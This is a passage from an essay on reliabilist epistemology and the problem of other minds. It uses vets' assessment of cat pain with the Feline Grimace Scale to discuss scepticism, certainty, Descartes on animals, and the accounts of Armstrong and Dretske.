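# Reliabilism and knowledge of other minds, human and animal

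## Other minds, animal minds and what counts as evidence

A vet checks on a cat an hour after an operation. The cat's ears are flattened and turned outwards, its eyes are narrowed, and its head hangs below its shoulders. The vet concludes that the cat is in pain and gives it a painkiller. The vet has only outward evidence for this claim about another creature's mind. People make such claims all the time, mostly about one another ("she is angry"), and some biologists now ask whether bees feel anything.

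The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone could know what another person or animal thinks or feels. Sceptics about other minds hold that nobody does know, often because they think knowledge requires certainty. Reliabilism is a family of views on which knowledge, or justified belief, depends instead on a reliable connection to the truth. If a view of this kind is right, a vet may know that a cat is in pain without being able to rule out every way of being wrong.

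Vets can assess pain from a cat's face using the Feline Grimace Scale. To develop it, Evangelista, Watanabe and colleagues (2019), in *Facial expressions of pain in cats*, filmed cats undisturbed in their cages, compared the faces of animals in pain with those of healthy ones, and found five features that differed. In cats in pain, the ears rotate outwards, the eyes narrow, the muzzle flattens from a round shape to an ellipse, the whiskers push forward, and the head drops. An observer scores each feature 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or doubtful and 2 if it is obvious, then divides the total by the highest possible score. A result above 0.39, in practice at least four points out of ten, indicates that the cat should get a painkiller. Clinical researchers use the scale in the same way in the trial *Effects of pregabalin added to a multimodal anesthetic protocol in cats*, where a score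 of four out of ten after spaying qualified a cat for an extra dose.

### Consciousness, sentience and two questions about animals

The word "consciousness" has several senses. Nobody disputes that cats are conscious in the sense of being awake or noticing the vet's hand. The disputed sense is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experience at all, so that there is "something it is like" to be the creature. That phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. Ned Block, also a philosopher, contrasted phenomenal consciousness with "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action. Someone can distinguish the two concepts and still treat one as evidence of the other, much as fever is evidence of influenza without being the same thing, a comparison made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's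 *Animal Consciousness*.

Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, though some authors use the word for phenomenal consciousness in general, which causes much confusion. A creature that saw colours but never felt anything as pleasant or unpleasant would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. The vet's claim about the cat implies both, since pain is an experience that feels bad.

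Research on animal minds has two questions to answer. The distribution question is which animals, besides humans, are conscious. The phenomenological question is what their experience is like, if they have any. Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to be a bat, but doubted that humans could ever find out what it is like. We may therefore be able to answer the distribution question even where we cannot answer the phenomenological one. The vet treats the distribution question as settled for cats and claims only that this cat now feels something bad, which is a small part of an answer to the phenomenological question. The vet need not say how feline pain compares with human pain. Whether bees are conscious at all is an open question.

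### Everyday doubt and radical doubt

A vet can be unsure about a cat's mind in two ways, which the philosopher Anita Avramides distinguished in 2015 as a "thin" and a "thick" sceptical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* explains the difference through Descartes, who began his doubt about the external world from the fact that the senses sometimes deceive and ended it with an evil demon who might be deceiving him about everything. The thin problem, like his starting point, is that I am sometimes wrong about what another person thinks or feels. The thick problem, like the demon, is that everyone except me might be an automaton that moves as I do but feels nothing, in which case mine is the only mind in the universe.

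The thin doubt is an everyday one that a vet can reduce by ordinary means. The cat may be frightened, or still groggy from the anaesthetic, so the vet can press gently near the wound or come back later. Université de Montréal's *Frequently asked questions*, written for vets who use the scale, advises reassessing in 15 to 20 minutes if a cat scores four out of ten and the vet is not certain that it is in pain. None of this reduces the thick doubt, because an automaton built to move exactly like a cat would flinch at the same touch, and its face would relax after the same injection.

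Reliabilists and some of their opponents think a vet can know something about a cat's mind without first answering the general doubt about whether we ever know other minds. In 1946, J. L. Austin had already separated the question of how we know that a person is angry from the question of whether we ever know it.

Animals complicate the division between thick and thin doubts a little. Hardly anyone treats doubt about other people's consciousness as a reason to act differently towards them, but doubt about the consciousness of fishes, octopuses and bees can be such a reason. These animals cannot describe their experience, and their bodies and nervous systems are very different from ours, so a scientist who has never worried about philosophical scepticism can sincerely wonder whether a bee feels anything. This doubt concerns whether there is any experience at all, as the thick doubt does, but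 it arises from gaps in the evidence.

### Truth, belief, justification and luck

According to a long-standing textbook analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. So even if the vet is right about the cat, the vet doesn't know it on this analysis unless the belief is justified.

Knowledge requires truth because nobody can know what is false. If the cat is merely drowsy, the vet does not know that it is in pain, however good the vet's grounds for thinking so. A claim can be true even if nobody can check it, as when a coin lands heads in an empty room. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure. A vet who has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that the cat is in pain, and gives the drug to be on the safe side, does not believe it in this sense. The justification requirement excludes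 guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes a man who is confident, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection, and externalists deny this.

Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who correctly deduces something from a justified belief is justified in believing that too. He then described Smith, who has applied for the same job as Jones. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces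 that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because it is made true by the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence was about the coins in Jones's.

A feline version needs only one real finding and some bad luck. Watanabe, Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Sedation with Dexmedetomidine–Butorphanol and Anesthesia with Propofol–Isoflurane*, gave healthy cats a common sedative mixture. Twenty minutes later the average face score stood at 0.51, well over the line for a painkiller, although the cats had undergone no surgery. Now imagine a vet who does not know that a colleague has sedated a cat. The vet scores the face and concludes that the cat is in pain. Imagine too that the cat really is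 in pain, from an inflamed bladder, but that this has not altered its face; the drug alone accounts for the score. The vet's belief is true and, by normal clinical standards, justified. It is also a fluke. (Watanabe's group had no interest in Gettier; they wanted to warn clinicians about misleading scores.)

The analysis still fails if we add that the believer must not have reasoned through a falsehood, as Smith did when he relied on Jones getting the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a park bench who sees what looks exactly like a dog in a field. It is a robot, but a real dog happens to be lying out of sight a few feet away. The man correctly believes that there is a dog in the field, and he seems to have inferred nothing, since he simply looked, yet he does not know it. In each of these cases the belief lacks a proper connection to the fact that makes it true.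 Reliabilism is one attempt to say what that connection must be.

### How much a sign is worth

Gettier's problem concerns a single belief, but a vet who reads faces every day also needs to know how often the method goes wrong. Four quantities matter for this.

The hit rate, called sensitivity in medical papers, is how often the sign appears when the condition is present. Here it is the proportion of cats in pain whose faces score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often the sign appears when the condition is absent. Papers usually report its complement, specificity, so a specificity of 85 per cent means a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how strongly the sign supports the condition. The base rate is how common the condition is in the group before anyone has looked for the sign.

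In an invented example, a pained face has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 as a sign of pain in cats. If a vet sees 2,000 cats and half are in pain, 900 of the 1,000 in pain have the face, and so do 150 of the other 1,000. A cat with the face is therefore in pain in 900 cases out of 1,050, a probability of 0.86. If the same vet sees 2,000 cats at routine check-ups, where only one in twenty is in pain, 90 of the 100 in pain have the face, but so do 285 of the other 1,900. The probability falls to 90 out of 375, or 0.24. The face and the vet's skill are the same in both settings, but in the second a cat with a pained face is probably not in pain.

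The general rule, which is a form of Bayes's theorem, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of pain given the sign = odds of pain beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio in the example is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. In the first setting, the prior odds of pain are 1 to 1 and become 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or 0.86. In the second, they are 1 to 19 and become 6 to 19, a probability of 6/25, or 0.24. It is easy to confuse the hit rate with the probability of pain, and the mistake is serious when the base rate is low.

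### The published figures for cats

The invented rates are close to the real ones. Evangelista and colleagues applied their scale to 110 images, 43 of cats in pain and 67 of cats not in pain. With the cutoff at 0.39, they correctly classified 39 of the 43 images of cats in pain, a hit rate of 90.7 per cent. They misclassified 9 of the other 67, a false-alarm rate of 13.4 per cent and so a specificity of 86.6 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 6.8. In 2025 Steagall, Monteiro and colleagues, in *Understanding the Feline Grimace Scale*, reported 92 per cent for both hit rate and specificity, from 891 scorings by vets and veterinary students, which gives a likelihood ratio of 11.5.

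In a trial reported by Evangelista et al. (2020) in *Clinical applicability of the Feline Grimace Scale*, 13 of 65 cats, one in five, needed an extra painkiller during the day after they were spayed. This helps in choosing a realistic base rate, though all the cats had already received pain relief and the share in pain at any one moment was presumably lower than one in five. The table gives the probability that a cat with a pained face is in pain, for each likelihood ratio and three base rates.

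| Likelihood ratio | Half in pain | One in five | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (invented rates) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 6.8 (2019 figures) | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 11.5 (2025 figures) | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The published rates may make the test look more accurate than it is. Forty of the 67 "no pain" images in the 2019 study showed healthy cats from a teaching colony, whose faces scored close to zero. If all nine false alarms came from the 27 images of hospital patients, the false-alarm rate among sick cats was one in three, and the likelihood ratio drops below 3. The researchers also chose the 0.39 cutoff because it did well on these same images. In the 2025 study, Steagall's group discarded twelve false alarms as outliers. In each, the face had scored eight or more out of ten, but the cat had not counted as being in pain.

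The definition of "in pain" matters more. No instrument measures a cat's pain directly, so Evangelista and colleagues compared the face scores with another scale, the Glasgow composite measure, on which an observer answers six questions about the cat's general appearance and its reaction to company and to touch. A score of four or more out of 16 counted as pain. They deliberately used an older version because the newer one includes the ears and muzzle, which would have made the comparison partly circular. However, the same team member gave both the Glasgow scores and the face scores behind the published rates. The 2025 figures also rest on behavioural scales.

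The rates measure how well a cat's face agrees with the rest of its behaviour, not whether either one indicates felt pain. Treatment provides some evidence that the face does. In the spaying trial, the average face score of the 13 cats fell from 0.47 to 0.21 within an hour of the extra painkiller. But a frightened cat may also crouch and resist handling, and Evangelista and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure their animals were in pain rather than stressed. They had left out very shy and feral cats to reduce this risk.

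## The argument that knowledge requires certainty

A sceptic can accept every published figure for the Feline Grimace Scale and still deny that any vet has ever known a cat to be in pain. Better figures would make no difference, because the sceptic doubts that behaviour of any kind is enough to establish feeling. The argument has three premises:

1. If someone knows that something is so, they are certain of it.
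2. If someone is certain that something is so, they can exclude every possibility that it is not.
3. Nobody can exclude the possibility that another creature is an automaton, which behaves as if it had feelings but has none.

Therefore nobody knows that another creature feels anything.

The first two premises amount to infallibilism, the view that knowing something requires evidence that excludes every possibility of error. The third rests on the thought that we have only a creature's behaviour to go on, and that an automaton could behave in the same way. It does not imply that automata exist, or even that they are likely. Examining the cat's brain as well as its behaviour would not help, because philosophers have described a zombie that matches a feeling creature nerve for nerve but feels nothing. Some philosophers doubt that a zombie is possible even in principle, but the sceptic needs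 only the claim that our evidence does not rule it out.

The argument applies to the minds of the vet's colleagues as much as to the cat's. If we replace the automaton with a deceiving demon, it also applies to the claim that the cat has four legs.

### Descartes's method of doubt

René Descartes made certainty the standard for knowledge while looking for a foundation for the sciences. In his *Meditations* (1641), he resolved to treat as certain only what he could not doubt. He considered that his senses might deceive him, then that he might be dreaming, and finally that a demon might be deceiving him. The dream and the demon are sceptical hypotheses. *Contemporary Skepticism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a sceptical hypothesis as one that is incompatible with what we think we know but would seem no different to us from normal circumstances. The possibility that the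 cat is an automaton is also a sceptical hypothesis, since its face would look the same to the vet.

Descartes found that the demon could not deceive him about one belief, "I think, therefore I am". Nobody can be wrong in believing this, because only a thinker can believe it. Believing something about another mind does not make it true, so the vet could believe that the cat is in pain when it is not.

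Descartes did not hold everyday beliefs to this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* mentions that he distinguished strict knowledge (*scientia*) from a less demanding kind (*cognitio*) and recognised a "moral" certainty that is enough to act on. A vet could easily be morally certain that a cat is in pain.

### Feeling sure, excluding error and methods that cannot fail

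The sceptic's conclusion follows only if "certain" means the same thing in both premises, but the word has at least three meanings.

The word "certainty" can describe how sure a person feels. The philosopher Jason Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, calls this subjective certainty and defines it as the highest degree of confidence, or a credence of 1. It requires neither evidence nor truth, so the man who was confident about the coin for no reason could have been subjectively certain.

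The word can also describe how good someone's evidence is. For Stanley, a claim is epistemically certain if a person knows it, or could know it, on evidence that justifies it to the highest degree. Many sceptics take this to mean that the evidence must logically entail the claim, so that nobody could have that evidence and be mistaken. We say that a person is certain of something when we mean that they feel sure, and that *it is* certain when we mean that the evidence is conclusive.

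A method can also be certain. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, David Papineau counts a method as certain if it could not possibly produce a false belief, whether or not its user is aware of this. A reliable method, by contrast, generally produces true beliefs in the world as it is. If the face scale never misjudged a real cat, it would be 100 per cent reliable but still not certain, because it would misjudge a feline automaton if there were one.

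A person can hold a belief that could not be false without having any evidence for it. Someone who guessed in 1700 that Fermat's Last Theorem was true held such a belief, because mathematical truths are necessary. But that person had no proof, since none existed until the 1990s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses another conjecture to raise the same difficulty for defining certainty simply as the impossibility of being wrong.

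### Unger's defence of the first premise

Peter Unger gave the best-known modern defence of the premise that knowing requires being certain in a 1971 article, "A Defense of Skepticism", and a 1975 book, *Ignorance*. He thought that people are certain of hardly anything, and concluded that hardly anyone knows anything.

Unger began with what he called absolute terms, such as "flat". A surface is flat only if no surface could be flatter, so a billiard table, which has tiny bumps, is not strictly flat. He held that "certain" works the same way. Someone who is certain of something has no doubt about it at all, so nobody can be more certain of anything else. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, applies this test to 45 + 56 = 101 and to the existence of cars, asking in each case whether people are more certain of anything else. By Unger's standard,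 a vet who is slightly surer of the sum than of a cat's pain is not certain that the cat is in pain.

Unger argued that knowledge requires certainty because sentences like "She really knows that the cat is in pain, but she isn't certain of it" sound contradictory. Philosophers use the same kind of test to show that knowledge requires truth, since "she knows that the cat is in pain, but it isn't" also sounds contradictory. Unger considered an obvious counterexample, in which a student in an oral examination fumbles and then says, without confidence, that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. The examiner concludes that the student knew the answer. Unger replied that we often speak loosely, and that stressing the word (she *really* knows) brings out its literal meaning.

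Stanley answers that certainty, unlike truth and belief, fails the tests for being a requirement of knowledge. "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivial, but "everyone is certain of everything she knows" does not. If I say that I know Bill came to the party, it is pointless to add "in fact, he did", but not "in fact, I'm certain that he did". If knowing included being certain, both additions would be pointless. "John knows that snow is purple" also sounds false without stress on any word. "I know it, but I'm not certain of it" sounds odd, but it sounds fine to say of a cautious friend that he knows it but is only fairly certain. Stanley attributes the oddity to the rules of assertion. A speaker who flatly asserts something implies that they are certain of it, so adding "but I'm not certain" takes that back.

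These points count heavily against the idea that knowing requires feeling sure, but less against the idea that it requires conclusive evidence. Stanley grants that "John knows that Bush is president, though it's not certain that he is" sounds odd even though it is about someone else. He explains this case too, on the grounds that anyone who says John knows that Bush is president is also asserting that Bush is president. But the sceptic has a rival explanation, and we can't tell from the sentences alone which is right.

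Unger also argued that knowing something would entitle a person to be absolutely certain of it, and that nobody is ever entitled to such certainty, because it is dogmatic. A vet who was absolutely certain that a cat was in pain would treat any later evidence to the contrary as misleading, even a colleague's admission that he had just sedated it. Nobody should think this way, but one can equally conclude that the vet may know the cat is in pain and still be ready to change her mind. Douven and Olders (2008), in *Unger's argument for skepticism revisited*, examined Unger's case for both steps and found none of it tenable.

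Even if Unger is right that knowledge requires certainty, people can still have many correct and reasonable beliefs. As Batty (2008) points out in *Unger, "A Defense of Skepticism"*, Unger accepted this but thought that knowledge takes much more. On his view, a vet may reasonably believe that a cat is in pain and reasonably give it a painkiller, but she cannot claim to know that it is in pain.

### Does "certain" keep one meaning?

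If "certain" means feeling sure, the premise that certainty excludes every possibility of error is false. People can feel sure of anything, as the man with the coin did without any evidence.

If certainty means having evidence that excludes error, then the premise that certainty requires such evidence is true by definition, and it is also plausible that our evidence does not exclude others being automatons. The doubtful premise is then that knowing requires certainty. Unger supported it with ordinary sentences, but the ordinary word "certain" is less strict than this definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has lost his wallet. His wife suggests that it might be in the restaurant, and he says that this is impossible because he didn't go there. By the strict standard, what he says is false, since his evidence does not logically exclude it, and his wife would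 be right to say that the wallet might be on the Moon. Hardly anyone would accept these verdicts. So if the ordinary use of "certain" supports the claim that knowing requires certainty, it does so only for a kind of certainty that does not exclude every possibility of error.

The argument can use "certain" in the same sense throughout if the word describes a method that could not possibly produce a false belief. The vet would then need such a method to know that a cat is in pain. Reading the cat's behaviour would mislead her if it were an automaton, so, according to the argument, she does not know that it is in pain.

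The sentences about feeling sure don't help defend this demand on methods, and Papineau thinks the demand may be a mistake. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's question of why we want knowledge and not just true beliefs. We cannot identify our false beliefs by inspecting them, because to believe something is already to take it to be true. We can only form our beliefs by processes that generally lead to true ones. According to Papineau, knowledge is a true belief formed by such a process, and a process is good enough if it would fail only in circumstances that never arise.

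Because people do not know exactly which circumstances they will meet, Papineau thinks they need processes that would work in all the circumstances their present information leaves open, not just in the actual world. A sceptic can object that the vet's information leaves open the possibility that the cat is an automaton. Papineau can answer only if the vet already has some information about the general nature of the world, including that cats are not automata. The real disagreement between sceptics and reliabilists is whether she may rely on that information without first proving it. Reliabilists say she may if she acquired it reliably.

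### Fallibilism and the second premise

Fallibilists hold that evidence can be good enough for knowledge without excluding every possibility of error. Some, including Stanley, deny that knowledge requires certainty. Others accept that it does but reject the second premise, that certainty requires excluding every possibility of error. On this view, the vet may be certain that the cat is in pain because her evidence justifies that belief as strongly as evidence can, even though it does not logically entail the belief's truth.

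Fred Dretske, whom Hauptli quotes, used Unger's own examples to defend a similar position. "Empty" is as absolute as "flat", because nothing can be emptier than an empty warehouse. Yet a warehouse with light bulbs in it can be empty, since light bulbs do not count as things when we ask whether a warehouse is empty. Dretske suggested that knowledge is absolute in the same way, in that a person who knows something can exclude every *relevant* alternative and may ignore the rest. The vet has to exclude sedation, and perhaps fear, but not the automaton.

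Dretske admitted that the standard for what counts is "peculiarly spongy and relative", and this matters a good deal with animals. Vets can treat the possibility that cats feel nothing as irrelevant, because nobody they work with has any reason to take it seriously. But serious biologists do raise the possibility that bees feel nothing, because of the evidence about bees, and it is hard to see how a biologist could ignore it and still claim to know that bees are sentient. So Dretske's reply may support vets' claims to know that cats are sentient without supporting anyone's claim to know that bees are.

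Infallibilists object that "I know that the cat is in pain, but it might be an automaton that feels nothing" sounds inconsistent, though it should be acceptable if fallibilism is true. Fallibilists commonly reply that people usually mention a possibility only when it deserves attention. Mentioning the automaton therefore suggests a real chance that the cat is one, and this suggestion conflicts with the claim to know, even if the two statements could both be true.

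### Descartes on animals

Descartes demanded certainty and called animals machines, but he did not infer that animals lack minds from the fact that nobody could be certain they have them. In December 1648 Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher and an admirer, wrote to him protesting against the "deadly and murderous sentiment" that animals have neither life nor sense. More described a starving dog that snatches some food, slinks off with its head down and seems to be on guard against punishment, and asked how it could do all this if it were not conscious of its misdeed.

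Descartes replied to Henry More in a letter of February 1649, translated in Cohen's *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine* (1936). He held that nobody can prove that animals think, because he could explain everything they do by the arrangement of their parts. But he didn't think anyone could prove the opposite either, since the human mind cannot "penetrate into the inmost recesses of the animal being".

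Descartes then asked whether animals probably think, and concluded that they probably don't. He reasoned that since people can build automata that move without thinking, nature should be able to build better ones. He also believed that anything that thinks has an immortal soul, and he thought it less likely that gnats and caterpillars have immortal souls than that they move like machines. His main reason was that no animal had ever used real language, as opposed to showing anger, fear or hunger. Missing organs could not explain this, he argued, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words and people born deaf invent signs (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Animal Minds*). Henry More objected that dogs beg at table with little barks and a paw on the elbow, and that babies do not talk either. Descartes answered that the dog's signs merely accompany its passions, and that babies have the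 same nature as the adults they become.

Cohen remarks that the letter is unusually moderate, since Descartes had claimed in an earlier work to have a strict proof that animals do not think. The letter also shows that he would not have accepted the sceptic's third premise about people. He called language the one certain sign of thought in a body, so he believed that one kind of behaviour does rule out a mindless machine. But language cannot rule out the modern zombie, which by definition talks exactly as its feeling double does.

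In the letters Descartes denies that animals think, but scholars dispute whether he also denied that they feel. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, separated seven claims that readers tend to conflate: that animals are machines, that they are automata, that they do not think, that they have no language, that they have no self-consciousness, that they have no consciousness, and that they are totally without feeling. He argued that Descartes held the first five, was vague about consciousness, and did not hold that animals feel nothing. At the time, an automaton was something that moves itself, and Descartes called the human body a machine too. In the February letter he told More that he did not deny that animals have sensation, in so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He had also written, in 1646, that a magpie trained with treats to say good day to its mistress is expressing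 its hope of eating. Harrison (1992), in *Descartes on Animals*, adds that Descartes never concluded that God is not to blame for the suffering of animals because they do not suffer, although followers such as Malebranche did.

The main evidence on the other side is a 1640 letter to Marin Mersenne, in which Descartes wrote that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals make the movements that accompany pain in us but do not have pain in the strict sense. Hatfield, in *Animals*, takes this at face value and reads Descartes as holding that feeling requires a mind, which animals lack. The "sensation" Descartes allowed them in 1649 would then be a purely bodily process, as Cohen also reads it. Even Cottingham concedes that animal feelings have no place in Descartes's division of the world into thinking minds and extended matter. Both the letter to Mersenne and the example of the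 hopeful magpie are hard to explain away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also advises caution because nobody is sure how Descartes's terms correspond to "phenomenal consciousness".

### The absence of consciousness and Griffin's complaint

The certainty argument also rules out knowing that an animal lacks a mind. To know that an amoeba feels nothing, a biologist would have to exclude the possibility that it feels something without showing it. She cannot do that, just as a vet cannot exclude the possibility that her patient is an automaton. The American psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn wrote in her textbook *The Animal Mind* (1908), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even with the most primitive organisms "no one can prove the absence of consciousness". She therefore thought it permissible to speculate about what such creatures' experience would be like, if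 they have any. The lack of a disproof does not make it likely that amoebae are conscious.

The zoologist Donald Griffin complained that scientists demand proof that animals are conscious but not proof that they are not. In 2004 he and Gayle Speck used *pA* for the probability that an animal is aware or has a particular conscious experience. A *pA* of 1 means certainty that it does, and a *pA* of 0 means certainty that it does not. They said critics tend to conclude that *pA* is 0 because no one can show that it is 1. This is a mistake, because a probability below 1 may still be 0.99.

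Some of the critics may not have made this argument. A scientist can leave consciousness out of her explanations because she sees no way to study it, without believing that animals lack it. Griffin and Speck pointed to the "mechanomorphic" vocabulary in which scientists describe animal behaviour, but that vocabulary is weak evidence that the scientists believe *pA* is 0.

They also claimed that anyone who really thinks it impossible to learn anything about the experiences of other species must set *pA* at 0.5 in every case. This does not follow. If nothing can be learnt, every sign has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the rule for updating odds becomes:

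odds of awareness given the sign = odds of awareness beforehand × 1

Someone who began with a *pA* of 0.1 or 0.9 stays there. To arrive at 0.5, we need the further principle that possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to choose between them, and the result depends on how we divide them up. If a bee either feels something or feels nothing, *pA* is 1/2. But if we distinguish between a bee that has no experience, one whose experience is never pleasant or unpleasant, and one that is sentient, each possibility gets 1/3 and *pA* rises to 2/3, although we have learnt nothing about bees. The problem is worse with particular experiences. If we gave 0.5 to each of the claims that a flower looks wholly blue, wholly yellow and wholly red to the bee, the probabilities of these incompatible claims would add up to 1.5.

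Griffin and Speck's main complaint holds without the figure of 0.5. If no evidence can change *pA*, no evidence can lower it to 0, so a critic who sets it at 0 must have started with that value. No evidence could then raise it, because odds of 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still 0. Such a critic is as dogmatic as Unger's absolutely certain person, who dismisses all contrary evidence in advance.

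Scientists can also apply a double standard to animals and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* reports some philosophers' complaint that research on animal cognition has to meet a higher standard than research on human cognition. A biologist who demands proof that bees feel anything, but takes it for granted that her colleagues do, isn't necessarily applying a double standard. Her colleagues can tell her what they feel and have brains like hers, so a single standard, well short of certainty, could give different verdicts for colleagues and bees.

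Most scientists who are sceptical about animal consciousness today do not ask for certainty. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund defends agnosticism, arguing that we can only infer consciousness in other animals, never observe it, and that it is unclear whether science can make that inference. Other sceptics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typically question the quality of the evidence without concluding that animals lack consciousness. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, for instance, argues that circuits separate from those involved in conscious experience control much of what we call fear behaviour in people and other mammals. If he is right, an animal might freeze or flee without feeling afraid, and its behaviour would be weaker evidence of fear than it seems.

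## Knowledge as a reliable connection to the fact

The word "certain" also appears in one of the earliest reliabilist definitions of knowledge. In his 1929 note *Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. By "certain" he meant only that the person fully believes it. A vet who is sure that a cat is in pain meets this condition even if she cannot exclude the possibility that the cat is an automaton. If the cat is in pain, she knows it as long as she reached her belief by a reliable process.

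The note does not specify how often a reliable process may go wrong, but an essay Ramsey wrote in 1926 suggests how much confidence a fallible process warrants. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, discusses the essay's example of a man who always concludes that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. Ramsey thought the man's best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. By the same rule, and on the 2019 figures for the face scale, a vet who sees a pained face should have a credence of 0.87 that the cat is in pain if half her patients are in pain, and 0.26 if only one in twenty is. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau notes that a process that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time warrants a credence of 0.95, so if knowledge requires full belief, it seems to require a process that never fails. He adds that we usually count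 a high credence as belief, in which case a process need only be reliable enough to warrant that much confidence.

Later accounts disagree about whether the link between a known belief and the fact has exceptions. David Armstrong and Fred Dretske held that it has none, while Alvin Goldman came to allow some, at least for justified belief.

### Armstrong's thermometer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the Australian philosopher Armstrong compared beliefs with thermometer readings. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees only when the temperature is 20 degrees, because the laws of nature connect the two. A broken one stuck at 20 will sometimes be right, but only by luck. For Armstrong, a belief is knowledge when it is like the good thermometer's reading, so that a person in the same condition would not have the belief unless it were true.

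He made this exact in *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (1973), a chapter about beliefs that a person does not infer from other beliefs. For such a belief to be knowledge, the believer must have some property, H, such that anyone who has H and holds that belief is right. The account fits an experienced vet who sees at a glance that a cat is in pain better than it fits a beginner who adds up scores. For the vet, H would include having worked with cats for years and now looking at one closely in good light. H must also include the fact that the cat has had no sedative, because the vet would be wrong about a sedated cat. Perhaps it must also include the fact that the cat is used to being handled.

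H can be too specific. If H is the property of standing in this room at ten past three this afternoon, looking at this cat, only one person ever has it. If her belief is true, then everyone with H who holds that belief is right, so any lucky guess would pass the test. Armstrong therefore excluded properties so specific that the situation could not really recur. The question of how finely to describe a believer's situation or method is called the generality problem, and it affects most forms of reliabilism.

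The vet does not need to have heard of H or of any law connecting faces with pain. The Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith* credits Armstrong with introducing the word "externalist" in print for accounts like this, in which a true belief is knowledge because of a "natural relation" between the belief and the fact.

### Dretske on information

In Armstrong's account the belief itself is the reliable indicator. Dretske looked for the indicator in the belief's cause, such as the reading on a gauge or the look of a face. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, said that a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

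probability that s is F, given r and k = 1

probability that s is F, given k alone < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. The same signal can carry information to one person that it doesn't carry to another. If you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square, and you already know that only one other square was open to it, you learn where it is. Someone who didn't know that would learn only that it isn't on that square. Similarly, a cat's face might carry the information that the cat is in pain to a vet who knows it has had no sedative, but not to a vet who doesn't know this.

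Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, suppose that a cat's posture made it 0.91 probable that the cat was in pain and 0.91 probable that it had a fever. With a threshold of 0.9, the posture would carry both pieces of information. But if the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.83, so the posture would not carry the information that the cat had both. The second reason concerns chains of signals. The researchers who developed the face scale scored images of cats. If an image made it 0.91 probable that the ears were flattened, and flattened ears made pain 0.91 probable, the image could leave the probability of pain below 0.9, although each step met the threshold. Dretske thought that information must not be lost along such a chain, which he called the xerox principle. Third, no lower threshold fits our judgments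 about knowledge. If you draw a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, and adding more red balls does not seem to help.

Dretske holds that knowledge is belief that information causes or sustains. A friend has arranged to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If you hear these knocks and the pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, even though you heard the right pattern. Similarly, a vet who believes a cat is in pain only because it has a bandage does not know this from its face, however informative the face is.

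This explains why the subjects in Gettier's cases lack knowledge. Smith could be justified in believing that Jones would get the job, but he could not have the information that Jones would get it, because nobody can have the information that something is so when it isn't. The vet whose colleague has secretly sedated the cat also lacks the information that the cat is in pain. The drug may give cats in that clinic pained faces, so the probability of pain, given the face and what she knows, is below 1.

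Like the sceptic, Dretske held that people who know something cannot be wrong about it. But *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism* (Graham and Pedersen, 2020) distinguishes several senses in which a reason can exclude error. It can do so as a matter of logic, given the laws of nature, or given those laws and the actual circumstances. Sceptics demand the first and strongest kind of exclusion, whereas Dretske required only the last and weakest. A working fuel gauge that shows fuel excludes an empty tank in his sense, even though a broken gauge could show the same reading.

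### Does any face carry information?

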